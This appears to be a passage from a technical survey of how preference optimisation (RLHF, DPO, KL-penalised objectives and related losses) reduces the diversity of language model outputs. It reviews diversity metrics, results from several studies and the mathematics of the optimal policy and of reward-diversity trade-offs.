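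Karouzos and colleagues did not measure repetition within answers, but three of their results fit this explanation. The base model's EAD was lowest on stories, contested questions, WildBench and CRUXEval (predicting what code does). These four tasks also had the longest answers, averaging between 619 and 872 words across all models, and long answers leave more room for loops. The base model's EAD also varied most with the decoding settings on these tasks.

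That last result comes from running the base model at its recommended settings, temperature 1 and top-p 0.7. Its EAD on stories was 0.36 at those settings and 0.23 at temperature 0.6. Across the four tasks, switching to temperature 0.6 lowered EAD by 28% to 37%, but it lowered embedding distance by only 4% to 10% on stories, contested questions and WildBench. This would be expected if the lower temperature caused more looping but left the subjects of the answers much the same. Top-p also changed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of temperature.

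Temperature doesn't explain the whole rise, since the base model's EAD of 0.36 for stories is still far below the Think model's 0.80. But averaged over all 15 tasks, the base model scores 0.51 at its recommended settings, which shrinks the gap to the finished models from about 0.15 to 0.07. Think's EAD would then be higher than the base model's on eight tasks instead of ten. Whether post-training appears to raise or lower EAD can therefore depend on how the base model is sampled.

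The effect of length is harder to assess because the paper doesn't give the base model's own output lengths. It states that length does not explain the order of the models, but its evidence compares tasks rather than models, using lengths averaged over all 13 models and embedding distance as the only diversity measure. EAD would not have removed the effect of a length difference, because it corrects very little in a pool of only 16 answers. If the base model's loops ran on for thousands of tokens, they would have lowered its score further.

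### Fewer mistakes or fewer good answers

A model's answers become less varied when it stops making mistakes, because there are many ways to get a problem wrong. To separate this effect from a loss of variety among correct answers, Karouzos and colleagues used six tasks with answers that a program can check. They computed embedding distance once for all 16 answers to a prompt and once for only the correct ones. If the distance falls as much among correct answers as among all answers, the correct answers have become less varied too, but if it falls only among all answers, the drop comes mainly from fewer mistakes.

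On IFEval, for example, the distance among all answers fell by 0.153 between the base model and the finished Think model, from 0.349 to 0.196. Among correct answers, it fell by 0.146, from 0.333 to 0.187. Real narrowing therefore accounts for about 95% of the drop (0.146/0.153).

The paper's text gives different percentages from those that follow from its table of results for the finished models:

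| Task | Real narrowing, according to the text | Real narrowing, from the table |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 83% | 91–95% |
| Maths (three tasks) | 57–64% | 60–71% |
| MBPP | 38% | 62–65% |
| HumanEval | less than 10% | about 10% (Instruct) |

The text may average over more models than the two finished ones. Either way, most of the variety lost on IFEval was among acceptable answers, while nearly all of the variety lost on HumanEval was among programs that did not work. The base model solved very few HumanEval problems, with a success rate of 1.6% in one table and 18% in another. The MBPP estimate is too uncertain to show whether most of the loss there was harmful.

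The method probably understates real narrowing. It compares correct answers to the same prompt, so it needs at least two of them. A weak base model therefore gets a score on fewer problems, and probably on easier ones, which tend to have one obvious solution. Its correct answers might have been more varied if it had solved more of the hard problems.

Losing variety among correct answers reduces the gain from majority voting, a common way to improve accuracy on maths problems by sampling many answers and taking the most frequent result. On GSM8K, voting among 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy from 56.0% to 80.4%, while the finished Think model gained only 0.4 points. Think was already right 93% of the time, so it had little to gain.

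A fairer comparison is between two models with the same first-attempt accuracy. On MATH-Algebra, an RL-Zero model and the Think model without its reasoning both got about 49% right. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were about twice as varied, with an embedding distance of 0.119 compared with 0.055, and voting improved its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for the Think model. This is only one pair of models, and they also differ in their training.

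Distinct-n has the same ambiguity. If a base model writes 16 different broken programs and the trained model writes the same working one 16 times, distinct-n falls just as it would if a model went from 16 good plots to one. Computing it separately for correct answers would help on tasks where a program can check the answers, but stories have no such check.

### Sameness between different models

Preference optimisation could also make different models more alike. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found in *Artificial Hivemind* that aligned models from many families and of many sizes give very similar answers to open-ended questions. A distinct-n score for one model cannot show this, because it is computed only from that model's text.

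Suppose two models each write ten answers to a question, and no bigram occurs twice in either set, so each model has a distinct-2 of 1.0. Pooling the two sets lowers distinct-2 to 0.5 if they are identical but leaves it at 1.0 if they share no bigrams. Pooling would therefore reveal shared wording, but detecting the same ideas in different words requires a measure of meaning. Showing that post-training caused either kind of overlap would require running the same test on the corresponding base models.

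People who ask several models in the hope of regaining variety may still get little that is new, even though each model may look reasonably varied on its own.

### Why the results disagree

Kirk and colleagues and Karouzos and colleagues both tested summaries of Reddit posts, so a difference in task doesn't explain their conflicting scores. In the largest OPT model, RLHF cut per-prompt EAD from 0.79 to 0.07. In Olmo 3, DPO raised it from 0.76 to 0.79 for Think and from 0.69 to 0.71 for Instruct.

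Kirk and colleagues considered their summaries relatively short, though, whereas the Olmo models' summaries averaged 283 words on this task. A model that makes the same points each time usually has to reuse much of its wording in a one-sentence summary, but it can phrase most of its sentences differently in a 283-word one.

The starting point matters even more for the headline results. Karouzos and colleagues' largest increases in EAD are relative to a base model that probably loops. Kirk and colleagues started from an SFT model that already had an EAD of about 0.8, so any large change had to be a fall. Comparing the Olmo models before and after DPO removes this difference and leaves a much smaller rise, about 0.05 on average.

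Temperature probably doesn't explain the remaining difference. Kirk and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 and Karouzos and colleagues at 0.6. A lower temperature should make answers to the same prompt more alike, yet the Olmo models had the higher scores after preference optimisation.

The training also differed. Kirk and colleagues trained each model on one narrow task, using reinforcement learning against a single reward model, while Olmo's developers used DPO with between 200,000 and 260,000 preference pairs on many subjects. The experiments were about two years apart and used different base models, so nobody can tell from these two papers whether RLHF, narrow training or the age of the models caused the near-total collapse in OPT.

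Even within one study, whether diversity falls can depend on the prompts. One of the models Yang and colleagues trained became more repetitive on prompts that tested for harmful answers, but not on requests for advice.

Results for semantic diversity are more consistent. Per-prompt embedding distance fell in Kirk and colleagues' summaries and, at the DPO stage, on most of the Olmo tasks. It fell from 0.45 to 0.06 in the largest OPT model, but only from 0.12 to 0.10 on average for Think. All of these models are small by current standards. Testing whether the largest commercial models show a similar fall would require their intermediate checkpoints, which developers rarely release.

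### What a fall, a flat score or a rise shows

When the amount of text and the decoding settings are the same, a fall in distinct-n shows that the model's wording has become more repetitive. A small fall has many harmless explanations, such as a standard format or fewer mistakes, but a very large one does not. If 16 answers to a prompt score close to 1/16, they are nearly identical, and confirming this does not require a measure of meaning. Whether such repetition is a fault depends on the prompt.

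A flat distinct-n score is almost no evidence about whether a model has collapsed. The largest OPT model's across-prompt EAD stayed at 0.87 while its per-prompt EAD fell to 0.07. The RLHF models in *Predicting vs. Acting* matched the base models on n-gram diversity but repeated whole sentences from one answer to the next. A researcher would need to check per-prompt diversity, longer n-grams and diversity of meaning before taking a flat score as a sign that the model has not collapsed.

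A rise in distinct-n shows only that repeated n-grams make up a smaller share of the text. When the comparison is with a base model, the score may have risen because the model stopped looping, even if its answers became more alike. Researchers can test for this by also scoring each answer separately. They can also use the formula of Lippe and colleagues, which ignores repetition within an answer, so that only wording shared between answers lowers the score.

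Take the 16 looping stories again, and suppose that the same model after training writes 16 stories of the same length. Each new story has 900 different bigrams out of 999, but many of them also occur in other stories, so the pool contains only 9,600 different ones:

| Model | Each story alone | All stories pooled | Pooled, ignoring repetition within stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, with loops | 0.22 | 0.22 | 1.00 |
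| After training | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.67 |

Ordinary distinct-2 rises from 0.22 to 0.60, even though the stories share no bigrams at first and many afterwards. The same cause could explain Karouzos and colleagues' figures for WritingPrompts, but confirming this would require separate scores for each story.

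## Why does preference optimisation narrow a model's outputs?

Researchers have proposed four causes: the objective that preference optimisation maximises, the human judgements it learns from, the way DPO-like losses change the model, and the chat format. Several of them can act at once. The argument about the objective is the most exact, because the objective has a known solution.

### The policy that training aims for

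Write π_ref for the reference model (π₀ in the earlier formula for the RLHF objective) and r(x,y) for the reward of answer y to prompt x. Four steps lead to the policy, meaning the distribution over answers, that maximises this objective:

1. As a sum over all possible answers, the objective is J = Σ π(y|x) · [r(x,y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))].
2. Define π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z, where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.
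3. Solving this definition for r(x,y) and substituting it into the objective gives J = β log Z − β · KL(π, π*).
4. Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is zero when two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. J is therefore highest when π = π*.

DPO rests on the same formula, so the argument applies to it too. Z cancels when two answers are compared:

π*(a|x)/π*(b|x) = [π_ref(a|x)/π_ref(b|x)] · exp((r(x,a) − r(x,b))/β).

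If two answers have equal rewards, the exponential is 1 and the ratio of their probabilities stays the same. If their rewards differ by 0.1 and β = 0.05, the ratio is multiplied by e², about 7.4, so two answers that were equally likely end up at 88% and 12%.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue from this formula that outputs collapse because training works as specified. At β = 0.001, which they describe as a commonly used value, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the ratio by e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³. Much smaller gaps also matter. If ten answers start out equally likely and have rewards of 0.91, 0.92 and so on up to 1.00, few people would notice the difference in quality, but training at β = 0.01 reduces the effective number of answers from 10 to 2.2.

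When a program marks each answer right or wrong, correct answers usually receive equal rewards. If the reference model gives two correct answers in a ratio of 90 to 10, the optimal policy keeps that ratio at any value of β. Lowering β removes wrong answers but doesn't make the rarer correct answer more likely relative to the common one.

When rewards differ, a higher β favours familiar answers and a lower β favours better ones. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' examples, an answer with a reward of 0.75 has a reference log-probability of −4.05, and one with a reward of 1.0 has −5.95. The two are equally likely only when β = 0.25/1.90, about 0.13. With many good answers, a single β is unlikely to give them all equal probability.

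Here, "mode collapse" can mean either that training removes diversity or that it fails to add any. GX-Chen and colleagues call a solution multimodal only if every high-reward answer has a high probability. A policy that keeps a 90/10 split from the reference model fails that test, even though training did not create the imbalance. When correct answers have equal rewards, the optimal policy is as varied among them as the reference model was, so the formula explains only why training doesn't add diversity. The optimal policy becomes narrower among good answers only when their rewards are unequal.

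### Whether the penalty protects diversity

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula, that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse. It argues that because an exponential is never zero, every answer the reference model could give keeps some probability. The premise is correct, but an answer with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ will almost never be sampled, so it adds no diversity in practice.

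The penalty does strongly discourage exact repetition when β is high. A model that always writes the same answer has a KL divergence of −log π_ref(y|x) from the reference model. If the reference model gives a particular summary a probability of e⁻⁴⁰, the penalty for always writing it is 40β, which is 2 units of reward at β = 0.05 but only 0.04 at β = 0.001. A value of β is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the rewards.

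Some researchers blame the direction of the KL divergence. The usual version, reverse KL, averages over the trained model's own answers, and textbooks describe it as mode-seeking. Forward KL averages over the reference model's answers and has a reputation for covering every mode. GX-Chen and colleagues show that a forward penalty has a different optimum:

π*(y|x) = β · π_ref(y|x) / (Λ − r(x,y)),

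where Λ is a constant above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Equal rewards again leave the old ratio unchanged, and a low β again favours the highest reward. The direction still affects how far the policy narrows. For two equally likely answers with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, the ratio at β = 0.05 is 4.2 under the forward penalty and 7.4 under the reverse one. At β = 0.001 it is about 200 under the forward penalty, which leaves the second answer 0.5%. Such an answer would still turn up occasionally in a large sample.

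These optima assume that the model can represent any distribution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a model that can only approximate the ideal policy. Suppose one reachable policy is broad, with 95% valid answers and a KL divergence of 1 from the reference model, while another is narrow, with 99% valid answers and a divergence of 5. If a valid answer earns 1 and an invalid one 0, the broad policy has the higher objective when β is above 0.01, and the narrow policy does when β is below 0.01. A small β can thus favour a narrow policy even if all valid answers have the same reward. The paper calls this a qualitative prediction, and its importance depends on how badly real language models approximate the ideal policy.

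In their own experiment, GX-Chen and colleagues also found more collapse than their formula predicts. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to output a random number, either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format and 0 for anything else. The optimal policy keeps the starting model's ratio of 1s to 2s, yet all but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving only one number. That number was usually 1, which the starting model favoured, but not always. An optimum that preserves the ratio cannot explain a run that ended on 2.

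Random drift probably contributed. If the starting model gave both numbers equally often, dropping one would add a penalty of only β · ln 2, which is 0.0007 at β = 0.001, so little would correct a run that had drifted towards one number by chance. When GX-Chen and colleagues raised the reward of the rarer valid number to offset the reference model's preference, many runs kept both numbers in nearly equal shares. This is good evidence that the rewards and the reference model affect the outcome, though it doesn't show that ordinary training reaches its theoretical optimum.

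With a reward model trained on preferences, the loss was much smaller. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on real user requests with two similar algorithms, GRPO and RLOO, which judge each sampled answer against others to the same prompt:

| Model | EAD | Embedding distance | Different answers (NoveltyBench count) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| After GRPO | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
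| After RLOO | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |

The standard errors are about 0.015 for EAD, 0.009 for embedding distance and 0.25 for the count. The rise in EAD is therefore clear, the fall in embedding distance is about twice its uncertainty, and the count hardly changed. As with Olmo 3, wording became more varied while meaning became somewhat less varied. Factors such as 10⁴³ describe the end point of unlimited training, and real training stops much earlier.

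### Credit for common answers

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, look at the path of training instead of its end point. Expected return multiplies each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability, so common outcomes contribute more to each update. For a simplified model that picks directly among outcomes and has no KL penalty, they prove that

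d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ.

Here pᵢ is the probability of outcome i, and its advantage aᵢ is its reward minus the current average reward.

Suppose a model gives one correct answer 30% of the time, another correct answer 20% of the time, and wrong answers the other 50%. Correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, so both correct answers have an advantage of 0.5. Under softmax policy gradient, the gap between their logits initially grows in proportion to 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.05, so the model increasingly favours the more common answer although the two are equally good. By the time wrong answers have fallen to 1%, the split between the correct ones has moved from 60/40 to a little over 80/20. This shift occurs during training even though the KL-penalised optimum has a 60/40 split.

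As wrong answers disappear, the advantage of the correct ones approaches zero and the drift slows down. If every outcome earns the same reward, all advantages are exactly zero and the equation predicts no drift. Sinha and colleagues' claim that eventual collapse is unavoidable is therefore too strong. An early lead can also be reversed, contrary to their claim. If a common answer with a reward of 0.9 has reached 90% and a better one with a reward of 1.0 has the other 10%, the average reward is 0.91, so the common answer has a negative advantage and starts to become less common. A KL penalty adds a term that pulls the ratio back, contrary to their statement that the equation holds whatever the penalty.

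Experiments show that a policy can concentrate strongly on outcomes that are easy to reach because many paths lead to them. In a small grid world, 35 paths led to outcome A and seven to outcome B, with equal rewards. Choosing evenly among the paths would reach A 83% of the time, but a policy trained with GRPO and a bonus for randomness reached it in nearly 100% of samples. Language models may similarly favour one idea over another if it can be worded in many more ways.

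Sinha and colleagues also trained language models on HypoSpace, a benchmark of problems with a known set of valid answers, such as all causal graphs that fit some data. With GRPO and a KL penalty, the trained models' samples covered 16%, 32% and 9.5% of the valid answers in the benchmark's three domains. Dividing each reward by how often the model had just sampled that outcome raised coverage to 44%, 90% and 61%. This is direct evidence that the way training credits common outcomes affects diversity. However, the comparison doesn't include the models before training, so it doesn't show how much coverage GRPO removed. The rewards also came from programs rather than human preferences.

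### A taste for typical text

Both arguments so far would apply to a perfect reward. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that human preferences are themselves biased towards familiar text. They cite psychological findings that people like what they have met before and find easily processed statements more truthful. A base model's probabilities reflect which text is common, so they model the reward as

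r(x,y) = r_true(x,y) + α log π_ref(y|x),

plus noise, where r_true is the real quality of the answer and α is the strength of the bias. Inserting this into the optimal policy gives

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(x,y)/β).

Among answers of equal quality, training raises the original ratio of their probabilities to the power 1 + α/β. If α/β = 4, the power is 5, and a 60/40 split becomes 0.6⁵ to 0.4⁵, or about 88/12. The effect resembles sampling whole answers at temperature 0.2. Setting the token temperature to 0.2 would have a different effect, because the exponent applies to the probability of a complete answer.

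To estimate α, Zhang, Yu and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for both correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers, with each pair answering the same prompt and having equal correctness ratings, then tested whether the answer with the higher probability under a base model also tended to get a higher helpfulness rating. It did, with an estimated α of 0.57 ± 0.07 using Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 ± 0.07 using GLM 4.5.

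The association is firmly established for this dataset, but its cause is less clear. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, organisation or relevance, and a base model may give higher probability to the better-written one. In that case, the raters would be rewarding quality as well as familiarity.

The size of the effect on training is also uncertain. The estimate uses the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. If raters respond to the average and all the answers have 100 tokens, the exponent with α/β = 4 is only 1 + 4/100 = 1.04, and a 60/40 split barely changes. The estimated α is also in units of HelpSteer's rating scale, so it can't be combined directly with the β from another training run. The bias has therefore been measured in the ratings, but its claimed central role in mode collapse remains a hypothesis. A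 direct test would train the same model on preference data with and without the bias.

### Majorities and compromises

Preferences can narrow outputs without any taste for typical text. Reward models usually follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the difference in reward between two answers is the logarithm of the odds that people prefer the first. If 60% prefer answer a and 40% prefer b, the difference is ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41. For two answers that the reference model finds equally likely, the optimal policy has

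π*(a|x)/π*(b|x) = (0.6/0.4)^(1/β).

At β = 1, the model gives the two answers in the same 60/40 proportion as people's preferences. At β = 0.1, it gives answer a about 98% of the time. The reference model can also distort the result. If it already favoured a by 80 to 20, the split at β = 1 would be 86/14. Xiao and colleagues (2024) studied this effect, which they call preference collapse, and Zhang, Yu and colleagues cite that work as showing that RLHF amplifies majority-style answers.

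Averaging the preferences of people who disagree can even favour an answer that few of them like best. Suppose 45% of annotators rank three answers A, C, B, another 45% rank them B, C, A, and the remaining 10% put C first and split evenly between A and B for second place. C then beats both A and B by 55 to 45, so a single reward model gives it the highest reward. If the reference model assigns all three answers equal probability, the optimal policy at β = 0.05 gives C about 97% of the time.

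Skobelev and colleagues cite a proof that averaging the preferences of annotators with different criteria amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. They point out that this average hides the annotators' disagreement even with more preference data, which would only make the reward a more accurate estimate of the average.

Unlike preference optimisation, supervised fine-tuning has no built-in preference for majority answers. If its target is the full range of human answers, a model that imitates them perfectly gives minority answers as often as people do.

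### When better ranking ruins the text

DPO-like losses can also fail because they depend only on the difference between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers. Suppose training lowers the preferred answer's log-probability from −100 to −130 and the rejected answer's from −110 to −190. The margin grows from 10 to 60, so the loss falls even though the preferred answer has become far less likely. Razin and colleagues (2025) call this likelihood displacement. The lost probability must go to answers outside the pair, which the loss does not measure.

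Displacement doesn't necessarily reduce diversity, since the lost probability may spread over many answers. Ren and Sutherland (2025) found that pushing down rejected tokens tends to squeeze probability towards tokens the model already favoured, which would reduce diversity. In *ECHO*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) describe a more extreme outcome in which the probability goes to one token the model had hardly ever used.

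Researchers trained Llama-2-7B on 5,383 lists of four driving decisions, ranked by how serious the physical consequences would be. The loss scored each decision by its average log-probability per token and trained the model to score better decisions higher. The trained model ranked the best decision first on 99.5% of 600 unseen lists. But when asked to generate text, it repeated the meaningless token "textt" over and over in almost every sample. By then, 89% of the probability lost by other tokens had gone to that token.

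The cause of the collapse was a shift in the model's final hidden state, the list of numbers from which it computes a score for each possible next token. Training added nearly the same shift at every position, in both preferred and rejected answers. In four collapsing runs, this shared shift lowered the log-probability of both answers by 15 to 65 nats per token (a nat is one unit of natural logarithm), but changed the margin between them by only 0.2 to 2.7 nats on average, so it had little effect on the loss. The shift also boosted a particular token at every position. Once the boost exceeded the original model's preference for its usual first choice, that token could become the most likely choice instead.

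Li, Javanmardi and colleagues confirmed this by direct intervention, which gives it stronger causal evidence than most other explanations of collapse. Adding the shift to an untrained base model made the same token dominate its output on every held-out prompt, while random shifts of the same size did not. Subtracting half of the shift's effect from the collapsed model reduced the share of degenerate answers from 100% to 0% on 60 prompts.

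The same loss caused collapse in 14 of 17 base-model lineages, though some needed up to six times the original amount of training to collapse. Twelve collapsed onto a single token. In the other two, most samples cycled through forms of one word, "collision" or "crash". Two of the three that did not collapse were tested only up to three times the original amount.

Textbook DPO did not collapse, even with three times as much training. The comparison on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, suggests that losses differ in how large a margin they demand before they almost stop pushing:

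| Loss | Margin demanded, nats per token | Degenerate samples |
|---|---|---|
| Per-token ranking | 42 | 99% |
| Per-token ranking with a reference model | 42 | 99% |
| SimPO | 2.4 | 0.7% |
| SimPO, all parameters trained, three times as long | 2.4 | 80% |
| Textbook DPO | 0.3 | 3% |
| Textbook DPO, three times as long | 0.3 | 1% |

SimPO resembles DPO but averages log-probability per token and has no reference model. Standard DPO sums log-probability over the whole answer, so an answer of average length here (182 tokens) needs only a small margin per token to reach the required total. Adding a reference model to the per-token loss did not prevent collapse, so the reference model does not explain why DPO avoided it.

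Distinct-n detects single-token collapse better than any other kind of collapse. An answer that repeats one token 100 times contains 99 identical bigrams, so its distinct-2 is 1/99, or about 0.01.

Related failures are harder to catch. In Gemma-2-9B, forms of "crash" dominated 11 of the 12 saved samples, but the standard repetition check flagged none of the run's samples as degenerate. SimPO, applied to a base model with its usual setting, produced strings of unrelated words, and a public reward model scored the original model's answer higher on about nine prompts in ten. Distinct-2 would probably be high for these strings, as for other nonsense.

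These results don't show that ordinary chat models collapse in the same way. Most runs started from base models without supervised fine-tuning, used one random seed, and applied a loss that demanded an unusually large margin. When training started from a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B with SimPO's official settings, the shift still grew, but no single token dominated the outputs. Two reward models at first scored the trained model's answers higher than the starting model's on 63% to 65% of prompts, but on only 33% to 34% after three times as much training.

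The experiments show that accuracy on held-out comparisons is not a sufficient check. Across 17 runs on UltraFeedback, models that ranked answers better tended to write worse ones. The rank correlations between a model's accuracy and its win rate against the base model, as judged by two outside reward models, were −0.78 and −0.79.

### The chat template

A prompt's format can narrow a model's answers even when the model's weights stay the same. Chat models receive each message inside a template, with markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. Yun, An and colleagues (*The Price of Format*, 2025) compared this template with a plain instruction for five instruction-tuned models on nine tasks, all at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9. For six tasks, they sampled ten answers to each of 512 prompts and measured embedding distance. For the other three, they generated 1,024 answers to one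 request and measured the variety of topics, places or titles.

The plain instruction gave more diverse output in 41 of the 45 comparisons. For completions of short everyday stories from the ROCStories dataset, the embedding distance for Llama-3-8B-Instruct was 0.19 with the template and 0.38 without it. When asked for random news, one model produced mostly science stories with the template, but also produced sport, health and politics stories with the plain instruction.

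Yun and colleagues then removed the template in stages. Replacing the special markers with meaningless ones in the same layout made the output only a little more varied. Removing the markers but keeping the plain words "user" and "assistant" increased variety further, though the output was still less varied than with the instruction alone. The template also lowered the entropy of the next-token distribution early in the answer. Yun and colleagues infer that models learn during instruction tuning to associate the conversational layout with a narrow style of answer.

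The template can narrow a model's outputs even without preference optimisation. Tulu-3-8B-SFT, one of the five models, had received supervised fine-tuning but no preference optimisation, and its embedding distance on ROCStories rose from 0.39 to 0.56 without the template. The effect may be larger after preference optimisation, but a comparison of five unrelated models can't establish this.

Some of the recovered variety may be unwanted, because without the template an instruction-tuned model may treat the instruction as text to continue, as a base model does, and drift into other kinds of writing. Embedding distance would count that drift as diversity. Yun and colleagues also fine-tuned one model with several formats and found that keeping the training format when using the model was important for maths problems and checkable instructions, but made little difference to factual questions.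 The experiment shows that finished models can still produce a wider range of text, but it doesn't show that this text is equally good.

### Which causes fit the observed losses

Olmo 3 lost the most diversity during supervised fine-tuning, and Karouzos and colleagues link that loss to narrow training data. The arguments about rewards or preferences do not explain this loss, and they do not directly explain the collapse of text-davinci-002, which had no RLHF training of its own.

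The optimal-policy formula is better suited to explaining the almost identical summaries that Kirk and colleagues found after RLHF. It is proven, and it predicts that outputs will be strongly concentrated whenever reward gaps are large compared with β. The kind of drift that Sinha and colleagues describe could also have contributed. But both explanations remain conjectures for those models until someone compares the summaries with the rewards and reference probabilities that produced them.

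During Olmo 3's DPO stage, outputs became less varied in meaning while EAD rose, which rules out widespread repetition of one token. Either majority preferences or a bias toward typical text could produce this pattern, because many differently worded answers can share the most popular content. Researchers have measured the typicality bias and derived the majority effect mathematically, but they have not measured how much either contributed to Olmo 3's loss of diversity. To separate the two effects, a developer would have to train copies of one model with the same prompts and decoding settings, changing only β in some runs and only the preference data in others.

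## How much diversity does a higher reward cost?

For each level of mean reward, there is a maximum diversity that any policy could reach. Plotting these maximums gives a curve that shows how quickly diversity has to fall as reward rises. A policy on the curve can increase its reward only by becoming less diverse. If a policy is below the curve, it could become more diverse without losing any reward, so some of its lost diversity was unnecessary.

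### Four equally likely answers

Suppose the reference model gives four answers to a prompt with equal probability, and the reward model scores them 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. The optimal policy multiplies each probability by exp(r/β) and rescales them to add up to 1:

| β | Share of the best answer | Mean reward | Effective number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 25% | 0.70 | 4.0 |
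| 1 | 33% | 0.75 | 3.8 |
| 0.5 | 41% | 0.80 | 3.4 |
| 0.2 | 64% | 0.90 | 2.1 |
| 0.1 | 86% | 0.97 | 1.3 |
| 0.05 | 98% | 1.00 | 1.0 |

Raising the mean reward from 0.70 to 0.75 reduces diversity by 0.2 of an answer, and the next increase of 0.05 reduces it by more than twice as much. When the mean reward is close to 1.00, only the best answer is left.

These policies lie on the curve if entropy is the measure of diversity. *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (Pan, Hong and colleagues, 2026) shows that the highest-entropy policy with at least a given mean reward has probabilities proportional to exp(λr), for some constant λ. When the reference model gives all answers equal probability, this is the RLHF policy with λ = 1/β. These policies fall slightly short of the maximum effective number, which is 2.2 at a mean reward of 0.90, compared with 2.1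 in the table.

When the reference model splits its probability unevenly between equally good answers, the RLHF policy keeps that split and so falls below the curve. With two such answers, a 90/10 split has an effective number of 1.2, while an even split would earn the same reward with an effective number of 2.

This doesn't mean developers should drop the reference model, because the formula of Pan and colleagues covers every possible text, and the vast majority of possible texts are nonsense. If texts worth 0 outnumbered texts worth 1 by 10¹⁰⁰ to one, λ would have to reach about 230 before the good texts got half the probability. A useful curve has to be limited to answers that a fluent model might plausibly give.

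### Two tests of the KL coefficient

According to the table, a higher β should increase diversity and reduce reward. This happened in one experiment, but in another a higher β reduced both.

Kirk and colleagues trained their LLaMA 7B summariser with KL coefficients of 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1.0. They measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to a reference summary. Higher coefficients generally lowered both summary quality and per-prompt diversity. They concluded that adjusting the coefficient cannot trade quality for diversity. They reported the results only as charts, so the size of the drop is hard to state exactly.

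In *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Sun, Chai and colleagues (2025) compared KL penalty coefficients of 0.05 and 0.075 on the smaller model, Gemma-2B. They sampled ten answers per prompt and measured quality with the reward model they had used in training. The higher coefficient raised diversity and lowered reward in both ordinary RLHF and their own method, which adds a reward for novelty. They cite Kirk and colleagues as evidence that the KL penalty strongly influences this balance, although in that study a higher penalty lowered diversity.

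Sun and colleagues' result agrees with the theory. If two answers differ in reward by 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the better answer over the worse one by 7.4 when β is 0.05, but by only 3.8 when β is 0.075.

The optimal policy for a very high penalty coefficient β should stay close to the SFT model, which was much more varied than the RLHF model. Kirk and colleagues' result therefore can't describe the optimal policy, and their training probably did not reach it at high β. A learning rate that works at β = 0.05 may be too high when the penalty is 20 times heavier. The algorithm also estimates the penalty from sampled tokens, so a higher β amplifies the noise in the training signal. Their setup then rescaled that signal to a standard size, which can keep updates large even when there is little left to learn. These explanations are conjectures. The error bars on their charts show variation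 between prompts rather than between training runs.

The two results may also be compatible. Sun and colleagues tested a 50% increase in β, while Kirk and colleagues tested a hundredfold range, so diversity could rise at first as β increases, then fall once the penalty disrupts training. The same β may also have been a stronger penalty in one experiment than in the other, because its strength depends on the scale of the rewards.

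Sun and colleagues also report scores before and after ordinary RLHF, which give two points for each model. These are their results for summaries of Reddit posts:

| Model | Reward, SFT → RLHF | EAD, SFT → RLHF | Embedding distance, SFT → RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | −0.52 → 0.90 | 0.84 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.30 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.62 → 2.02 | 0.83 → 0.66 | 0.46 → 0.24 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.31 → 1.14 | 0.83 → 0.69 | 0.45 → 0.30 |
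| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.32 → 3.33 | 0.82 → 0.74 | 0.44 → 0.33 |

Every model gained reward and lost diversity, though none came close to writing the same summary ten times. Two points per model aren't enough to tell whether the loss was necessary, because the RLHF models may be much less diverse than they could be at the same reward.

Plain distinct-n fell more steeply in the same experiment, from 0.36 to 0.12 for Gemma-7B. For ten short summaries and a full vocabulary, EAD and distinct-n should be nearly equal. Here EAD is two to six times as high, so at least one calculation must differ from the standard formula. On general instructions, Gemma-7B's distinct-n rose from 0.21 to 0.23 while its EAD fell from 0.76 to 0.74.

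### Changing the penalty itself

Instead of changing β, a developer can replace the reverse KL divergence with another measure of distance from the reference model. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, extended DPO to several such measures. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two, and α-divergences form a family between reverse and forward KL. Wang and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's preference data about helpful and harmless answers, then sampled 25 answers per prompt at temperature 1 and top-p 0.95:

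| Divergence | Accuracy | distinct-2 | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL (ordinary DPO) | 67.19% | 0.151 | 0.880 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 66.80% | 0.159 | 0.878 |
| α = 0.3 | 59.77% | 0.199 | 0.849 |
| α = 0.5 | 61.72% | 0.206 | 0.841 |
| α = 0.7 | 57.42% | 0.202 | 0.839 |
| Forward KL | 54.30% | 0.210 | 0.834 |

Ordinary DPO had the highest accuracy and the least variety, while forward KL had the lowest accuracy and the most variety. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off that developers can adjust to suit the application.

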